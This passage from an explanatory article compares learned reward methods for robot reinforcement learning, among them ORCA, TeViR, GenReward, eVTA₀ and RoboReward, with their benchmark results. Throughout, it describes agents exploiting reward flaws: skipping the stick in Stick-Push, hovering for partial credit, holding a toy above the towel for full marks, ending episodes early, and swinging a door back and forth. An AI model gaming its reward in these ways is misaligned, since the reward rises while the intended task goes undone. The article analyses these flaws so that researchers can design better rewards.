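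Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-World tasks with one video each, and sped up the last four fifths of every video by five to ten times. They scored agents by how quickly they succeeded and how long they stayed successful, with 1 meaning as good as the expert. ORCA averaged 0.50, and a simple rule that counted completed subgoals scored 0.16. The frame-matching methods did worse, with TemporalOT averaging 0.11, optimal transport 0.04 and dynamic time warping 0.01.

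ORCA's agents spent the first half of their training on TemporalOT's reward. On Stick-Push, where the arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it, an agent without this pretraining ignored the stick and pushed the bottle directly. The arm starts close to the stick, so it already had partial credit for the early subgoals and could earn the rest by pushing the bottle. With the pretraining, the agent learned to use the stick.

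The preparation helps only if TemporalOT works at least a little. In four tasks where a simulated humanoid has to raise or lower its arms without falling, TemporalOT averaged 6.6 points. ORCA averaged 43.3 with the preparation and 62.9 without it.

ORCA also depends on how the program measures the distance between frames. When its Meta-World agents failed, they often followed the general motion but missed details, such as lining up the gripper with the object. Because the list of steps is fixed, the agent also fails if the video contains a step that the robot physically can't perform.

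### Generating the goal

An expert video shows one particular scene, and the agent's objects may be somewhere else. In TeViR, Chen and colleagues use a video model to produce a goal for the scene at hand. The model receives the first camera image and a written instruction, and it generates eight images that run from the start of the task to its completion. At each step, the agent earns

rₜ = similarity + 0.125 × h + final bonus + RND bonus.

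Here h is the position, counting from 0, of the generated image that best matches the agent's current image, and the similarity is how closely the two match. The final bonus is 1 if the current image is similar enough to the last generated image.

The agent has to match the furthest image it has unlocked, above a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9, before the next one counts, so it can't get credit for a late image straight away.

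An arm that waits halfway, at position 4, earns 0.5 per step plus the similarity. At the end, it earns at least 1.75 per step plus the similarity, so each step of waiting earns at least 1.25 less than a step at the end. When Chen and colleagues removed the position and final-bonus terms in tests on two tasks, agents often failed to learn.

However, any scene that looks enough like the last image earns the final bonus, whether or not the agent has gone through the earlier steps.

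The generated images also have to be right. When Chen and colleagues replaced one image in eight with an irrelevant or misplaced one, success at closing a window fell from 97% to 57%. With two replaced, it fell to 33%. Setting up the method takes work too. For each task, they recorded 30 expert videos from every camera position, and in simulation they tuned the weight of each camera by hand.

Wang and colleagues' method, GenReward, starts from CogVideoX, a large video model that others had trained. It compares the agent's recent video as a whole with a generated one. It also uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text, to choose a single goal frame. Another network then estimates how likely the agent is to reach that frame later, given its current state and action.

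This estimate looks ahead, so an action that leads towards the goal can earn more than one that only keeps the picture similar. It wouldn't rule out hovering by itself, because a hand just above a bowl stays in a position from which the goal is easy to reach. The incentive to finish comes mainly from the environment's own reward, which Wang and colleagues always add:

total reward = 0.01 × video similarity + 0.00001 × goal estimate + task reward

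Adding GenReward to the dense task reward raised the average return on Bin Picking from 398 to 822. On Reach, where the task reward was 0/1, adding it raised success from 25% to 85%. These results don't show that a generated goal can define a task, because every agent also trained with the task reward.

In the published settings, the program computes the learned rewards every 128 steps, or twice in a 256-step Meta-World episode. At a weight of 0.01, the video similarity can add only about 0.02 to a return in the hundreds. Wang and colleagues report that removing it hurt performance, but it is unclear why such a small term would matter.

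A generated goal image can show an unfinished task. In a video of a robot picking up an apple, the frame CLIP ranked highest showed the gripper not fully grasping the apple, although the second-ranked frame showed a proper grasp. An agent that matched the top frame exactly would stop just short of success. The video still helped in this case, presumably because the task reward covered the last part. Preparing the video model took seven days on 16 graphics cards.

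### Learning to recognise success

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, drop the expert video from the reward altogether. Their model, eVTA₀, estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed, given what the camera has shown so far:

pₜ = P(success | o₀, …, oₜ)

The model learns from the robot's own attempts, each with a single label at the end for success or failure. The training target for the last frame is that label. The target for every earlier frame is the model's own estimate for the next frame, so information about the outcome gradually spreads backwards.

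This works because a correct probability equals the average of the probabilities that may follow it. Suppose a grasp holds the bowl firmly half the time, leaving a 90% chance of success, and slips the other half, leaving a 30% chance. The chance of success before the grasp is then 60%.

Wu and colleagues use p − 1 rather than p as the reward, to avoid favouring longer episodes. A robot that hovers for 100 steps at p = 0.8 would collect +80 with p but −20 with p − 1. When the task is finished, p is close to 1, so p − 1 is close to 0.

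If the model keeps training on new attempts, the high probability it estimates for a hovering hand should also fall over time, because attempts that hover to the end fail. In two real-robot tasks, Wu and colleagues updated the model with new attempts as the policy changed. Success was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than when they trained the model once on the same amount of data.

Like VIPER's raw reward, p − 1 has a termination bias, so a robot could still gain by ending the episode early.

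On LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, eVTA₀ raised average success by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points across four groups of tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, it raised success by 10.8 points. Training with only the 0/1 outcome lowered success on that group by 1.4 points, and the progress model Robometer lowered it by 13.8.

Wu and colleagues' method relies partly on resemblance. It gives failed attempts a target above 0 if they look similar to successful ones, because some fail only by running out of time. That is reasonable for a slow attempt, but it could also give credit to a near-miss that was never going to work. The method also needs an outcome label for every training attempt, and its policies still began with imitation, using 20 demonstrations in one real-robot task and 60 in the other.

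A more general judge could remove the need to collect labels for each new task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete), given the instruction and a video of the whole attempt. The agent receives one score per episode, so it gains nothing extra by waiting.

Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing some videos with instructions the robot hadn't carried out and cutting others short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

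In a comparison of 22 models, Lee and colleagues' larger model had the lowest error, 0.67 points, against 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may be more accurate. The researchers then used the two judges to train a real robot arm and ran 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
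|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Some of the errors were basic. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the arm held the monkey in the air above the towel, so a robot could have earned the maximum score by holding it there.

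Partial credit can make stopping early attractive, even when the judge is accurate. Suppose an agent can stop with a score of 4 or attempt the last step, which gives it a 5 if it succeeds and a 2 if it fails. The attempt has a higher expected score only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. Scoring only 0 or 1 would remove this problem, but in Lee and colleagues' simulations, agents learned more slowly from a model trained to give binary scores than from one trained to give graded scores.

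### What an end state leaves out

Many rewards learned from human video also score frames by how late they come in the video. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, argue that such reward models can reward a failed attempt that looks like a demonstration, because their training videos show almost only successes. Suppose a robot reaches for a microwave's handle, misses it, and draws its arm back as if pulling. The arm ends up about where it should, and the only sign of failure is that the door is still closed.

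Verghese and Atkeson therefore base the reward on the objects. They track points on the microwave and train a model on human videos to predict how those points will move next. The agent earns

rₜ = Σ max(cos θ, 0),

where θ is the angle between a point's predicted and actual movement, and the sum covers all the points. If the door stays shut, its points don't move with the prediction, and the robot's convincing arm movement earns nothing. With ten robot demonstrations and about an hour of practice, the method raised success on a task by over 30%.

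However, the formula sets negative values to 0, so a robot isn't penalized for moving the door the wrong way. In principle, it could swing the door back and forth and earn reward each time it opened, much like Klassen's bicycle. Verghese and Atkeson suggest combining their reward with a judge such as RoboReward to check the result at the end.

In some tasks, how the agent acts is part of the goal. The last frame of a running video doesn't show whether the animal ran well. A glass that someone put down gently can look the same as one that fell a few centimetres and landed upright. An attempt at Stick-Push succeeds only if the stick moves the bottle. In these tasks, a reward for resembling the expert throughout uses information that an image of the end state lacks.

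A policy can still learn careful handling from an end image if rough handling visibly spoils the result. In Guzey and colleagues' experiments, turning the eraser and opening the mint tin required the hand to control its force. Without touch readings, the policy succeeded in none of ten trials with the eraser and one of ten with the tin. With them, it succeeded in five and seven, although the reward used the same images. Too much force presumably left the eraser or the tin in the wrong position, which lowered the reward. Excess force that left no visible trace would not have changed the reward.
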